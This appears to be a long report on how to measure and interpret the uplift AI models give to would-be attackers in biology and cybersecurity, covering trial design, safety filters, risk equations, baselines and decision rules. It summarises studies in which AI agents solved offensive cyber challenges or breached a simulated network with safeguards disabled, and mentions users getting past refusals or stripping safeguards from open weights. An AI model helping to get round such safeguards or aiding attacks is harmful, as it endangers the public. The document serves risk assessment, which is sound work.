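Uneven skill with AI rarely biases a large randomised trial. In a small trial, one group may end up with more experienced users by chance. A team can prevent this by sorting participants by experience and randomising within each level. Interviewees also suggested giving everyone an introductory course and setting a minimum skill level at recruitment.

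Even with balanced groups, the result applies only to people who use AI about as well as the participants did. Elicitation means using skill, prompting and tools to get the most useful help a model can give. Ordinary participants may fall well short of this, and Zhang and colleagues provide some of the clearest evidence of the gap.

The study compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology tasks, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants working with AI could use several leading models from mid-2025. Ten people without a scientific or technical background did the written and multiple-choice tasks, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47, who had such a background and could program, did the long coding tasks, usually one each, either with or without AI.

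The paper reports as its main result that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as controls (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, or about three and a half times. With a 5% baseline, the interval corresponds to an accuracy of about 12% to 27% with AI. This is clear evidence of uplift on these tasks, with two reservations about the design. The results on the written tasks come from only ten people. Those people also alternated between working with and without AI, so anything they learned from the models could have improved their later answers without AI.

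Novices with AI beat human experts, who had the internet but less time, on three of the four sets of tasks with expert scores. But the models often did better by themselves. On a test of molecular biology, novices with AI scored 25% and the best model alone scored 49%. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about laboratory research, the figures were 42% and 61%.

Novices may lose accuracy when they overrule a model, because they can't easily tell which of its answers are wrong. In the AI group, 83% tried to check what the models told them, and people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. The team did not assign anyone to defer, so those people may have differed in other ways. A user who learned when to trust the model could get more uplift from the same system. Readers can see how far users fall short of the model when a study reports both the AI group's score and the model's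 score on its own.

People using a model can score higher than the model does alone, though. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, novices with AI scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that people add something on open-ended problems. But some participants found the questions posted online, which could also explain the gap and led the team to stop collecting data for that test early.

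### Why written tests and laboratory work can disagree

Active Site's trial also gave novices models from mid-2025 and found no significant uplift on its main outcome. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* sets the two results side by side, and they can both be right.

Suppose AI raises the chance that a novice has a sound plan from 20% to 70%, and one in ten people with a sound plan can carry it out. A written test would show a rise of 50 percentage points. A laboratory trial would show a rise from 2% to 7%, which a study of Active Site's size would usually fail to detect. The success rate rises by a factor of 3.5 in both cases, but the laboratory estimate of that factor would be very uncertain because so few people would succeed.

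People often attribute the gap to tacit knowledge, know-how that is hard to write down and comes with practice. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that the term covers skills that vary widely in difficulty. Basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without it, while diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years of experience. In their view, people who treat these skills as one barrier overestimate the protection it gives. They point to the many students and amateurs who learn basic laboratory skills, but most students have teachers and a working laboratory, so their success is weaker evidence about someone who learns alone.

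The models' wrong advice in Active Site's trial is another part of the explanation. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) analysed the participants' chats in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a paper from a joint project of the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and RAND. They concluded that a lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. A wrong answer loses one mark in a written test but can waste days of work in a laboratory, where a novice may not find out which step caused the failure.

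A written test also supplies the question, whereas a person running a project has to work out what to ask. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested this part of the work without human participants. It gave AI agents the records from 20 decision points in real research projects and had them choose the next step. The best two agents, based on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratory had decided. One-sentence hints showed that the models had the relevant knowledge but did not apply it unprompted. The test is small, and each agent attempted each task only once. Still, it suggests that novices get less from a model than its exam scores would imply partly because they are the least able to supply such hints.

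### From participants to attackers

Students and other volunteers differ from attackers in ways that can make the uplift estimate too high or too low. A determined attacker would probably put more effort into getting help from a model, which would raise uplift, but also into learning without one, which would lower it. Studies usually supply the equipment and materials as well, so the success rates in both groups are a poor guide to how often someone who had to obtain these first would succeed.

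A short trial can also overstate or understate the effect of AI. If AI only makes people faster, the control group will catch up when it has more time, so a short trial overstates the final difference. If AI gets people past obstacles that would otherwise stop them for good, a short trial may end before the benefit shows. Researchers can get some evidence about which is happening by recording when each person succeeds and checking whether the gap between the groups is still growing at the end.

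Cost also influences whom researchers recruit. One of Paskov's interviewees studied legal work with law students because practising lawyers were too expensive. Another suggested using gradual product launches, in which some customers get a system before others, as natural experiments. This would bring in real users at little cost, though the order of access would have to be unrelated to their ability. It could work well for studying productivity but is much less useful for studying misuse, because the people of interest are rare and hide what they do.

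Cybersecurity is a second domain in which to test these problems. The UK AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to run a randomised trial with 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which used three chains of challenges, each representing a complete attack. Half the participants had AI chatbots. Differences in completion between the two groups were generally not statistically significant, and almost nobody in either group finished the harder chains.

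On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical skills. Most of the novices' gain came on the first questions. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift because AI seemed to give people some basic skills and the motivation to continue, rather than a steady advantage throughout. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. The differences in speed were not statistically significant, and because they cover only people who finished, random assignment no longer ensures that the groups being compared are alike.

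Safety filters affected this trial too. Half the people with AI met refusals, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages. Zhang and colleagues found no sign of difficulty with safeguards in what 90% of their AI group wrote, but a person may meet a refusal without mentioning it, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. A trial with filters measures the model and its filters together. Its result suits a decision about a hosted product, but it may understate the uplift from published weights, since users can try to remove the safeguards.

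Beginners gained most from AI in the RAND trial, but this may be partly because of their starting chance of success. Suppose AI multiplies everyone's odds of success by 4. A 0.1% chance then rises to 0.4%, a 20% chance to 50%, and a 95% chance to about 99%. The person who started at 20% gains 30 percentage points, and the other two gain less than 4 each. The group that gains most can therefore depend on the task's difficulty, since novices are in the middle range on an easy task and experts are on a very hard one.

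The hacking contest fits this account, although its teams were not randomly assigned. According to Help Net Security, AI teams had 3.2 times the solve rate of human-only teams overall but only 1.69 times among the top 5%, and their advantage was largest on challenges of medium difficulty. The tasks that matter most for catastrophic misuse are hard, so small gains for skilled people on easy tasks don't show that they would gain little on those hard tasks.

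An average also can't show whether a few people gained a lot. A rise of one percentage point could mean that everyone's chance of success rose by one point, or that one person in a hundred went from certain failure to certain success. The two cases produce identical data in a trial that observes each person once, either with AI or without it.

No published trial seems to have tested how much AI helps experienced scientists at the laboratory bench, who are the most important population missing from the research. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares studies with human participants from 2023 to 2026 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It includes a trial of Claude 3 with 30 experts, which found no significant uplift, but does not list it as laboratory work. The laboratory studies it lists include Active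 Site's trial with novices and a study for Anthropic of eight people whose level of experience it does not give. The ten participants in the Los Alamos pilot had no experience.

This is a serious gap, because an experienced person may lack only one or two pieces of knowledge that a model could supply. Trained scientists can also recognise some of the wrong advice that would mislead a novice. But they may already know most of what the model can tell them. Neither the novice trials nor the written tests can show which effect is larger.

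Such a trial would be expensive, and experts differ so much from each other that two small groups might be badly matched. A crossover design can avoid this mismatch by having each person do one task with AI and a similar task without it, in random order. The analyst then compares each person's two results, so differences in background matter much less. The two tasks have to be equally difficult, and what participants learn from AI in the first must not help them in the second, which is hard to ensure when people learn a lot from using the AI.

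### Routes that no trial tested

A study has to restrict what participants may attempt so that their results can be compared, but an attacker can choose whichever route looks most promising. One of Paskov's interviewees stressed that finding no uplift on one route does not rule out uplift on the others.

Suppose a novice has a 5% chance of success on route A with or without AI. On route B the chance is 1% without AI and 15% with it. A trial of route A would correctly find no uplift. But a novice who picks the better route goes from a 5% chance without AI to a 15% chance with it, so AI triples the chance of success. To show that a model gives no meaningful help, a developer would have to test every plausible route or explain why the results for one apply to the rest.

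Clear uplift on a single route is enough to show that the model can help with at least one way of doing the task, provided the trial is sound and its task realistic. The size of the increase in overall capability remains uncertain. If a third route already offered a 20% chance without AI, a person who knew about it would gain nothing from the improvement in route B.

A later test by RAND shows how much it can matter whether people use a chatbot or an agent. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, reused the challenges from the cybersecurity trial. The original participants had eight hours and a chatbot, whose advice they had to carry out themselves. This time the team gave the work to Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs on its own. It solved each challenge in under an hour, and all of them for less than $20 in total,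 with simple prompts and a little human help when a process got stuck.

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install the agent can now do these tasks. The inference is reasonable, but they recruited no novices to test it. They used newer models than the original trial, so their result doesn't separate the effect of using an agent from the effect of a better model. The targets also had no active defenders.

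When a system can complete a task by itself, its success rate is a rough minimum for what a user could achieve with it, provided the user can start it and filters don't block it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports such a test by the UK AI Security Institute. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a well-protected simulated company network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, but noted that a person steering the agent could improve the results. It had disabled the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. The test is therefore evidence of what the models can do, but only indirect evidence of uplift in a real attack.

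Physical work could change in a similar way if people can hand it to machines. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments and operate the instruments. A user of such a laboratory needs less practical skill, and a lack of that skill is what limits novices in a bench trial. People still built and stocked the Shanghai laboratory and fixed some of its failures. Turner points out that the published work does not show that novices could do anything dangerous there, or measure how much help they would get.

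No team can run a human trial for every route. Paskov's interviewees proposed that several organisations contribute to shared libraries of tasks, so that studies cover more ground at less cost. One also suggested asking specialists before a study begins how well its task represents the real one, and recording what each possible result would imply. This would help most with null results, because it would stop people from deciding afterwards that the tested route had been the decisive one. Interviewees also suggested cheap pilot studies with AI agents as participants, which could help a team decide which routes deserve a full human trial.

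### Which way each limitation pushes the estimate

The directions below compare the measured uplift with the uplift that matters for the decision.

| Limitation | Likely direction | Reason or exception |
|---|---|---|
| Control participants use AI | Too low | The effect shrinks to about 1 − c of its true size |
| Some of the AI group never use it | Too low for actual users | Correct for a question about offering access |
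| Groups share information | Usually too low | Too high if they compete for equipment, or if AI users help each other in ways a lone attacker could not |
| Control condition does not match the decision | Either | Too low if the control group has better tools than the decision assumes, too high if it has worse ones |
| Model changes during the study | Either | Depends on whether the update adds abilities or refusals |
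| Participants know their group | Either | Discouraged controls widen the gap, and controls with something to prove narrow it |
| Participants use AI poorly | Too low for skilled users | The model alone may outperform them |
| Safety filters are on | Too low for a version without them | Correct for a hosted product with the same filters |
| Written test in place of physical work | Usually too high in percentage points | A sound plan can still fail in practice |
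| Proxy population | Unclear | Motivation may improve results both with and without AI |
| Short time limit | Either | Too high if AI only saves time, too low if its benefit comes late |
| Task far too easy or too hard | Too low | Nearly everyone succeeds, or nearly everyone fails, in both groups |
| Average over all participants | Too low for those who gain most | Too high for those who gain least |
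| Untested routes | Usually too low | Too high if an easier route already existed without AI |

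## From a measured effect to a change in risk

Even after correction for all these limitations, an uplift estimate is still only a change in how often people succeed at a task. The harm that follows also depends on how many people try and how much damage each success does. For one kind of misuse over one year:

expected harm = attempts × probability that an attempt succeeds × average harm from a success

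If there are 10 attempts a year, each with a 1% chance of success, and each success kills 1,000 people, the expected harm is 100 deaths a year. This is an average over many possible years, and in most of them no attempt would succeed. A model that doubles the chance of success doubles the expected harm if the number of attempts and the deaths per success stay the same. But more people might try if they hear that AI makes the task easier, and a model could help an attacker do more damage. A trial can't measure either change, because the researchers decide how many people take part and what counts as success.

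Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, splits the equation into six terms to estimate the risk that an individual, or a group of up to five people, starts an epidemic. A trial can inform two of them:

| Term | Evidence available, in Righetti's view | What a trial can add |
|---|---|---|
| People with the relevant education and money | High | Nothing |
| Share who could do the laboratory work | Low | A direct estimate for people like the participants |
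| Share who could also manage everything outside the laboratory | Medium | Some evidence, if participants write plans |
| Share who try in a given year | Low | Nothing |
| Chance that an attack starts an epidemic | Low | Nothing |
| Deaths if it does | High | Nothing |

Righetti then asks what would happen if AI crossed two thresholds. The first is a trial finding that AI enables an extra 10 in every 100 science and technology graduates to do the laboratory work. The second is AI helping people write attack plans that an expert panel judges satisfactory. He estimates that the annual chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year. His 90% range for the higher figure is 0.15% to 13%. Eleven reviewers made their own estimates, with medians of 0.1% and 0.6%.

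Most of that rise comes from assumptions that go beyond the trial result. Righetti also assumes that the success rate doubles among people with biology PhDs and rises tenfold among people with less education than the graduates, and that everyone without a PhD becomes twice as likely to try. If only the graduates' laboratory success changes, his rounded figures give about a third of the increase. His other assumptions may be reasonable, but a reader who says that a 10-point trial result means a sevenfold rise is relying mainly on them.

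The number of attempts is especially hard to estimate because attacks are rare. Transformer notes that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs a year in the biological and biomedical sciences, so many people already have relevant skills, and almost none of them attack anyone. People who do try may give up. Righetti estimates that of those willing to spend a month on an attack, about a third would continue for three months and 8% for a year. AI that helps only the most persistent would therefore add little to the overall success rate.

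The equation also covers only one scenario at a time. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) acknowledges that decision-makers would ideally have a figure for total risk, and that choosing scenarios one by one favours those that have been common in the past. Adding up familiar scenarios will probably underestimate total risk if much of the danger lies in rare, extreme events.

### Gains that multiply and gains that hit a ceiling

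A project with several stages succeeds only if every stage does, so small improvements can compound. In the earlier example of five independent stages, raising the chance of passing each from 50% to 60% multiplies the chance of overall success by about 2.5 (1.2⁵), from 3.1% to 7.8%. A developer who dismisses each stage's gain as small would miss most of this effect.

A different project can start from almost the same success rate and gain much less from AI. Suppose four stages are easy, with a 90% chance each, and the fifth is hard, with a 5% chance. Overall success without AI is 3.3%. Even if AI made all four easy stages certain, overall success would rise only to 5%, about 1.5 times as high, because the hard stage would still have a 5% chance. If a later model then raised the hard stage to 10%, overall success would double.

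A trial of the whole project would find a success rate of about 3% in the control group in both cases. To tell the cases apart, researchers need to know where people fail and whether AI helps them at that point. A stage that nobody tests, such as obtaining materials without attracting attention, could be the one that limits overall success.

The factor of 2.5 also assumes that a person's chances at each stage don't depend on whether they passed the one before. If the same able people passed every stage, overall success would rise only from 50% to 60%. The assumption was far off in Active Site's trial, where multiplying the control group's success rates for the three core tasks gives about 1%, but 6.6% of the group completed all three. This was partly because participants had to succeed with the cells before they could start on the virus. An analyst who multiplies success rates across stages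 should therefore use each stage's rate among people who passed the earlier ones.

### Large ratios on small bases

An analyst who already has an estimate of the risk from some group can multiply it by the risk ratio. If the analyst instead has an estimate of the number of attempts, they need the risk difference, which gives the extra successes per attempt.

Suppose AI makes one group ten times as likely to succeed, raising its chance per attempt from one in a million to one in 100,000. For another group, AI raises the chance from 60% to 75%, a ratio of only 1.25. The second group's chance rises by 15 percentage points, which is more than 16,000 times the first group's increase. The first group would have to make that many times as many attempts for AI to add the same number of successes.

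The ratio is still useful for judging what safeguards could achieve. In the first group, AI accounts for 90% of the successes, so blocking the model would prevent nearly all of them, though there are very few. In the second group, blocking it would prevent only a fifth of the successes, because most of the people who succeeded would have done so without it. That fifth could still cause far more harm than the successes in the first group. A developer who requires a large ratio before acting may therefore overlook the group in which the model adds the most harm.

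Righetti assumes that AI raises laboratory success from 1% to 11% among graduates and from 20% to 40% among people with biology PhDs. The PhDs' success rate rises by a smaller ratio but by twice as many percentage points. He estimates that there are about 20 million graduates with enough money to try and only 150,000 PhDs, so AI adds 2 million capable graduates and 30,000 capable PhDs. He also assumes that a PhD is about ten times as likely as a graduate to attempt an attack, but graduates still account for more of the added risk.

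### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Marginal risk is the difference between the risk with a model and the risk under some baseline. Suppose attackers succeed 2% of the time without AI, 5% with the models already available and 6% with a new one. The new model triples the success rate compared with no AI, but raises it by a fifth compared with existing models. Developers' biological thresholds usually compare a model with "other available resources", which could mean either baseline, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025).

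Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a framework for assessing the marginal risk of models with public weights. An analyst first describes the threat, the existing risk and the existing defences, then looks for evidence that the model adds to the risk. The analyst then assesses how easily defences could adapt and states the remaining assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues judged seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. In their own preliminary analysis, they judged the marginal risk to be low for automated searches for software flaws and considerable for fake sexual images of real people. They note that the framework can't settle a release decision by itself, because it does not weigh benefits against risks.

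The case for using existing models as the baseline is that a developer controls only its own release. If an equally capable model is already public, withholding another may do little to stop an attacker, while legitimate users lose its benefits. OpenAI made this comparison before it published the weights of gpt-oss in 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that a version of gpt-oss trained to be as dangerous as possible scored below OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below its High level. It also reports that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities of open models, but would not substantially advance them. These results contributed to the decision to release it. The comparison tested the models alone, not people using them, so it shows similar capability but only suggests similar uplift.

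The argument for a baseline without AI is that small increases in risk add up. If each new model raises the success rate by a fifth compared with the previous one, ten releases multiply it by about six, from 2% to 12%. Every release passes the same test against its predecessor, and the total risk may become unacceptable without any single decision having made it so. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns of this pattern and finds that developers do not consistently specify which baseline they use. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further and rejects comparison with every available model, because some widely available ones already lack adequate safeguards and could cause significant harm.

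*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the 13 companies with published safety frameworks took competitors' models into account in them. Some of those policies have since changed, including Anthropic's. The argument for weakening safeguards to match a competitor's holds only if attackers know about the competitor's model, can easily switch to it and would gain nothing from using both.

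Suppose a little-known model with weak safeguards raises an attacker's chance of success from 2% to 6%, but only half of attackers know about it. The average success rate across all attackers is then 4%. If the developer of a famous model with the same abilities removes its filters and every attacker uses it, the average rises to 6%. The risk goes up by half even though the second model adds no new capability. A developer would find this increase hard to detect, since companies often know little about each other's safeguards.

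A developer can reasonably report both baselines, because they measure different things. The comparison with existing models estimates what this release would change. The comparison with no AI shows how far risk has risen altogether, which matters for deciding whether the whole industry needs stronger safeguards. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes Anthropic's new risk reports as an attempt to cover both, since the company is supposed to say when a model poses a risk in absolute terms even if it adds little to the risk from other models.

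An uplift trial can compare a new model with both no AI and existing models if it has a group for each of the three. The third group makes the trial more expensive, and the difference between the new model and existing models will usually be smaller and harder to detect than the difference between the new model and no AI.

### How far a result should move a belief

Most decision-makers have some view of a model's uplift before a trial begins. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which the result should change it:

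odds after the trial = odds before the trial × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed data if the claim is true divided by their probability if a rival claim is true.

In Active Site's trial, nine people completed the core tasks, four of them with AI. If AI made no difference, each success was about equally likely to come from either group, and the chance of exactly four from the AI group was about 25%. If AI doubled the success rate, about two-thirds of successes should have come from the AI group, and the chance of exactly four was about 10%. The likelihood ratio for a doubling against no effect is about 0.4. If AI increased success fivefold, the chance was 0.8%, and the ratio against no effect is about 0.03.

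Each row below considers only two possibilities, the stated effect and no effect:

| Effect of AI | Belief before the trial | Belief after it |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles success | 50% | 29% |
| Doubles success | 80% | 62% |
| Multiplies success by five | 50% | 3% |
| Multiplies success by five | 80% | 11% |

Someone who was fairly confident of a doubling can reasonably still think one more likely than not, but anyone who expected a fivefold effect for these novices and models should have largely abandoned that view.

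Someone who hears only that a trial was "not significant" learns less. If the trial had 36% power to detect an effect and a 5% false positive rate, the likelihood ratio for that result is (1 − 0.36) ÷ (1 − 0.05), or about 0.67. A 50% probability that the effect exists would fall only to 40%. With 90% power, the ratio would be about 0.1 and the probability would fall to 10%.

These calculations concern uplift among the participants. Doubts about whether the result carries over to attackers limit how much it can change beliefs about uplift for attackers. In an account published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, a member of the trial team notes that 40% of participants never uploaded an image to the models, which might have helped them troubleshoot. Suppose a decision-maker thinks that even if AI multiplied attackers' success by five, there would be a one-in-three chance that volunteers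 like these showed no benefit. The likelihood ratio then rises from 0.03 to about 0.35, and a 50% belief in fivefold uplift for attackers falls to 26% instead of 3%. Recruiting more volunteers could never push the ratio below a third, because it would not resolve whether volunteers' results apply to attackers.

### What experts and superforecasters expected

Researchers have also used people's forecasts to estimate how capability translates into risk. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. Participants estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They then estimated it again, assuming that AI had reached various capabilities or that governments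 and companies had introduced various safeguards.

| Assumption | Median expert estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with protection against jailbreaks and mandatory screening of DNA orders and customers | 0.4% |

The second and third estimates are hard to reconcile. If half of non-experts could make a virus, that would be much more direct evidence of danger than a high score on a written test, yet the experts estimated a slightly lower risk in that case. The gap is small and the experts may have interpreted the questions differently, but it is a reason not to treat the exact figures as measurements.

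Most of the experts expected AI to reach these capabilities between 2030 and 2040. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that o3 had matched a top team on the troubleshooting test by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers therefore implied a risk of 1.5%. But they may have assumed that a model able to pass the test would be much better at helping people in practice. Active Site's trial, which included o3, gave some reason to doubt that assumption.

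The institute later surveyed 77 people about the Active Site trial: 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compare their median forecasts for the three core tasks with the result:

| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
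| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The superforecasters came closest, but the differences between types of forecaster were not statistically significant, so the survey is weak evidence that general forecasting skill helps more than knowledge of virology.

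Before seeing the result, the median respondent put the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%. The middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. After seeing the result, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell to 0.2%. METR similarly reports that the result surprised most experts and led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat.

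Respondents learned that both the help from AI and the performance of novices without it fell short of their expectations. Either was a reason to lower their estimates, so the drop doesn't isolate the effect of the first. They had also seen each other's forecasts before the second survey, so its narrower range of answers may partly reflect people moving towards the group. METR's account treats the new information about unaided novices as one of the trial's main contributions, because experts had long disagreed about how well such novices would do.

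Respondents also considered hypothetical results from a repeat of the trial with newer models. If 25% of participants succeeded with AI and 5% without, the median risk forecast rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a fivefold uplift roughly doubled the forecast. If half the participants succeeded, the forecast was 1.3%. Both forecasts roughly fit a simple model in which about a third of the risk rises in proportion to novices' success and the rest stays the same. That would make sense, since the question covered laboratory accidents as well as deliberate attacks, and skilled people can also cause outbreaks. But the model is inferred from two medians, and the respondents did not say that they reasoned this way.

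Nobody can check a forecast of 0.3% a year by waiting to see what happens, since even a risk ten times higher would usually produce no outbreak in 2028. The forecasts of the trial's results were easier to test, and most respondents got them wrong. They overestimated success both with and without AI, but this doesn't show whether their estimates of outbreak risk are also too high, because those estimates also depend on intentions, defences and accidents, which the trial did not observe.

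## Deciding when the evidence is weak and the errors are unequal

Developers have to act on estimates like these before anyone can check them. Leaving out a needed safeguard could do far more damage than adding an unnecessary one, so a developer can have good reason to act on evidence that most scientists would call inconclusive.

### When a safeguard is worth its cost

Suppose a safeguard costs C, whether or not it turns out to be necessary. If the model gives dangerous uplift, the safeguard averts harm H. Otherwise it averts nothing. The possible losses are:

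| | Uplift is dangerous | Uplift is not dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| With the safeguard | C | C |
| Without it | H | 0 |

If p is the probability that the uplift is dangerous, the expected loss is C with the safeguard and pH without it. The safeguard is worth applying when pH is greater than C, or equivalently when:

p > C ÷ H

A safeguard that costs a tenth of the harm it would prevent is therefore worth applying once the probability of dangerous uplift passes 10%. H covers only the harm the safeguard would prevent. If half of attackers can get round a filter, H is half the total harm, and the probability has to be twice as high to justify the same cost. The rule applies what Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, calls the Bayes criterion, which is to choose the action with the best expected outcome.

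The Active Site trial shows how the rule works with a real result. The pooled estimate by Hong and colleagues was a risk ratio of 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). Suppose a developer regards a doubling of success as dangerous. An analyst can approximate the probability of a doubling by assuming that the logarithm of the ratio follows a bell curve. The logarithms of the interval's two ends are −0.30 and 0.96, so the curve has its centre at 0.33. A 95% interval spans 3.92 standard deviations, which makes the standard deviation 0.32. The logarithm of 2 is 0.69, and so:

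P(ratio > 2) = P(Z > (0.69 − 0.33) ÷ 0.32) ≈ 13%

Z is a standard normal variable. The same approximation gives an 85% probability that the ratio is above 1, close to the 85.5% from the full model.

On these figures, a safeguard is worth applying if its drawbacks amount to less than 13% of the harm it would avert, even though the interval is consistent with no effect. By the same rule, a safeguard can be not worth applying even after a highly significant result. If a model clearly doubles success at something that does little damage, a filter's drawbacks may outweigh the harm it prevents.

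The example's most important assumption is that the study's effect would be the same for real attackers. Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not be a suitable estimate of worst-case risk, or of what models could do with better tools built around them. Suppose a decision-maker thinks there is a 70% chance that the pooled estimate applies to real attackers, and a 40% chance of a doubling if it does not. The overall probability of a doubling is then 0.7 × 13% + 0.3 × 40%, or about 21%. Another decision-maker might put the chance of a doubling at only 2% if the estimate does not apply, because real attackers also have to find materials and equipment, which lowers the overall probability to about 10%. A safeguard that costs 15% of the harm it would avert if a doubling occurred would be worthwhile for the first decision-maker but not for the second.

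The probability of a doubling also depends on the outcome chosen. The pooled estimate describes a single typical task. For completing all three core tasks, the same model gives an interval of 0.69 to 2.35, which implies only about a 7% probability of a doubling.

The example also treats every ratio below 2 as harmless and every ratio above it as equally bad. If harm instead rises in proportion to the success rate, the developer needs only the average of the possible ratios. The pooled estimate of 1.42 is such an average, so expected harm from misuse would rise by 42%. On the bell-curve approximation, ratios above 2 account for only about two-fifths of that increase, so a developer who asks only whether the success rate has at least doubled would ignore most of it.

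The harm is usually harder to estimate than the ratio. If a safeguard costs $50 million a year and would avert between $100 million and $10 billion of harm, the probability needed to justify it ranges from 50% down to 0.5%. The rule can't settle a case like that, but it shows that a better estimate of harm would help more than a narrower interval for uplift.

### Inductive risk

Douglas, a philosopher of science, describes inductive risk as the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. The term comes from Carl Hempel, but Richard Rudner had already made a well-known version of the argument in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner argued that this decision depends on how serious a mistake would be, so people should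 demand more confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

Choosing a significance level involves the same judgement, even when researchers adopt the usual 5% out of habit. Douglas explains in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that this choice sets a balance between false positives and false negatives.

Take a trial with 340 people per group, which has 80% power to detect a rise in success from 5% to 10% at the usual one-sided level. Suppose AI is equally likely to have this effect or none, and that the developer applies a safeguard only if the result is significant. In the table, the worse of the two errors counts as a loss of 10 and the other as a loss of 1:

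| Significance level | Chance of missing a real doubling | Expected loss if a miss is worse | Expected loss if a false alarm is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 54% | 2.68 | 0.29 |
| 5% | 20% | 1.03 | 0.35 |
| 20% | 5% | 0.35 | 1.03 |

Of the three levels, the strictest is the best choice when false alarms do more harm than misses, but by far the worst when misses do more harm. A researcher who picks a level without considering the consequences still favours one kind of error over the other.

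Jeffrey accepted that the consequences matter but drew the opposite conclusion about who should weigh them. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that has passed a test for live virus. The test may give enough confidence to inoculate pet monkeys but not enough to inoculate children. If the scientist declares the batch safe or unsafe, at least one decision may go wrong. Always using the strictest standard does not help, because it would wrongly withhold the vaccine from the monkeys. Jeffrey concluded that scientists should report the probability and leave the doctor and the vet to apply it to their own decisions.

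Rudner had anticipated this answer. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 90% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 90%, and that this too requires judging whether the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey replied that it is not a scientist's business to accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities. But he conceded that his view needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines probability and would be hard to put into practice.

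Douglas's reply to Jeffrey is stronger than Rudner's because it doesn't depend on the final report. Scientists face inductive risk earlier, when they choose a method, classify ambiguous data and interpret results. Decision-makers seldom see these choices, so they can't correct for them, even if the scientists report only a probability. Active Site's team, for instance, had to decide how much virus counted as a success and which statistical model to use for the pooled estimate.

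Douglas also argues that values can help decide how much evidence is enough, but are not evidence themselves. Neither a developer's wish to launch on time nor the horror of an epidemic is evidence of how much uplift a model provides.

For uplift studies, Jeffrey is right that the last step should be to report a probability. One trial may inform decisions about a public chatbot, an unfiltered version for vetted biologists and the publication of the weights, and an error would be more serious in some of these cases than in others. A probability can be used in all three decisions, unlike a single verdict of "safe" or "unsafe". But Douglas is also right that researchers make value judgements before that step, so the people who use the probability need to know what those judgements were.

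Advisers may have less freedom than Jeffrey's scientist. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, argues that they have to make value judgements for practical reasons, partly because of the form they must report results in. A safety team that has to say whether a model has reached a threshold is in this position. If the team thinks the probability is 13%, answering yes or no means deciding which error to risk.

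### When nobody can defend a probability

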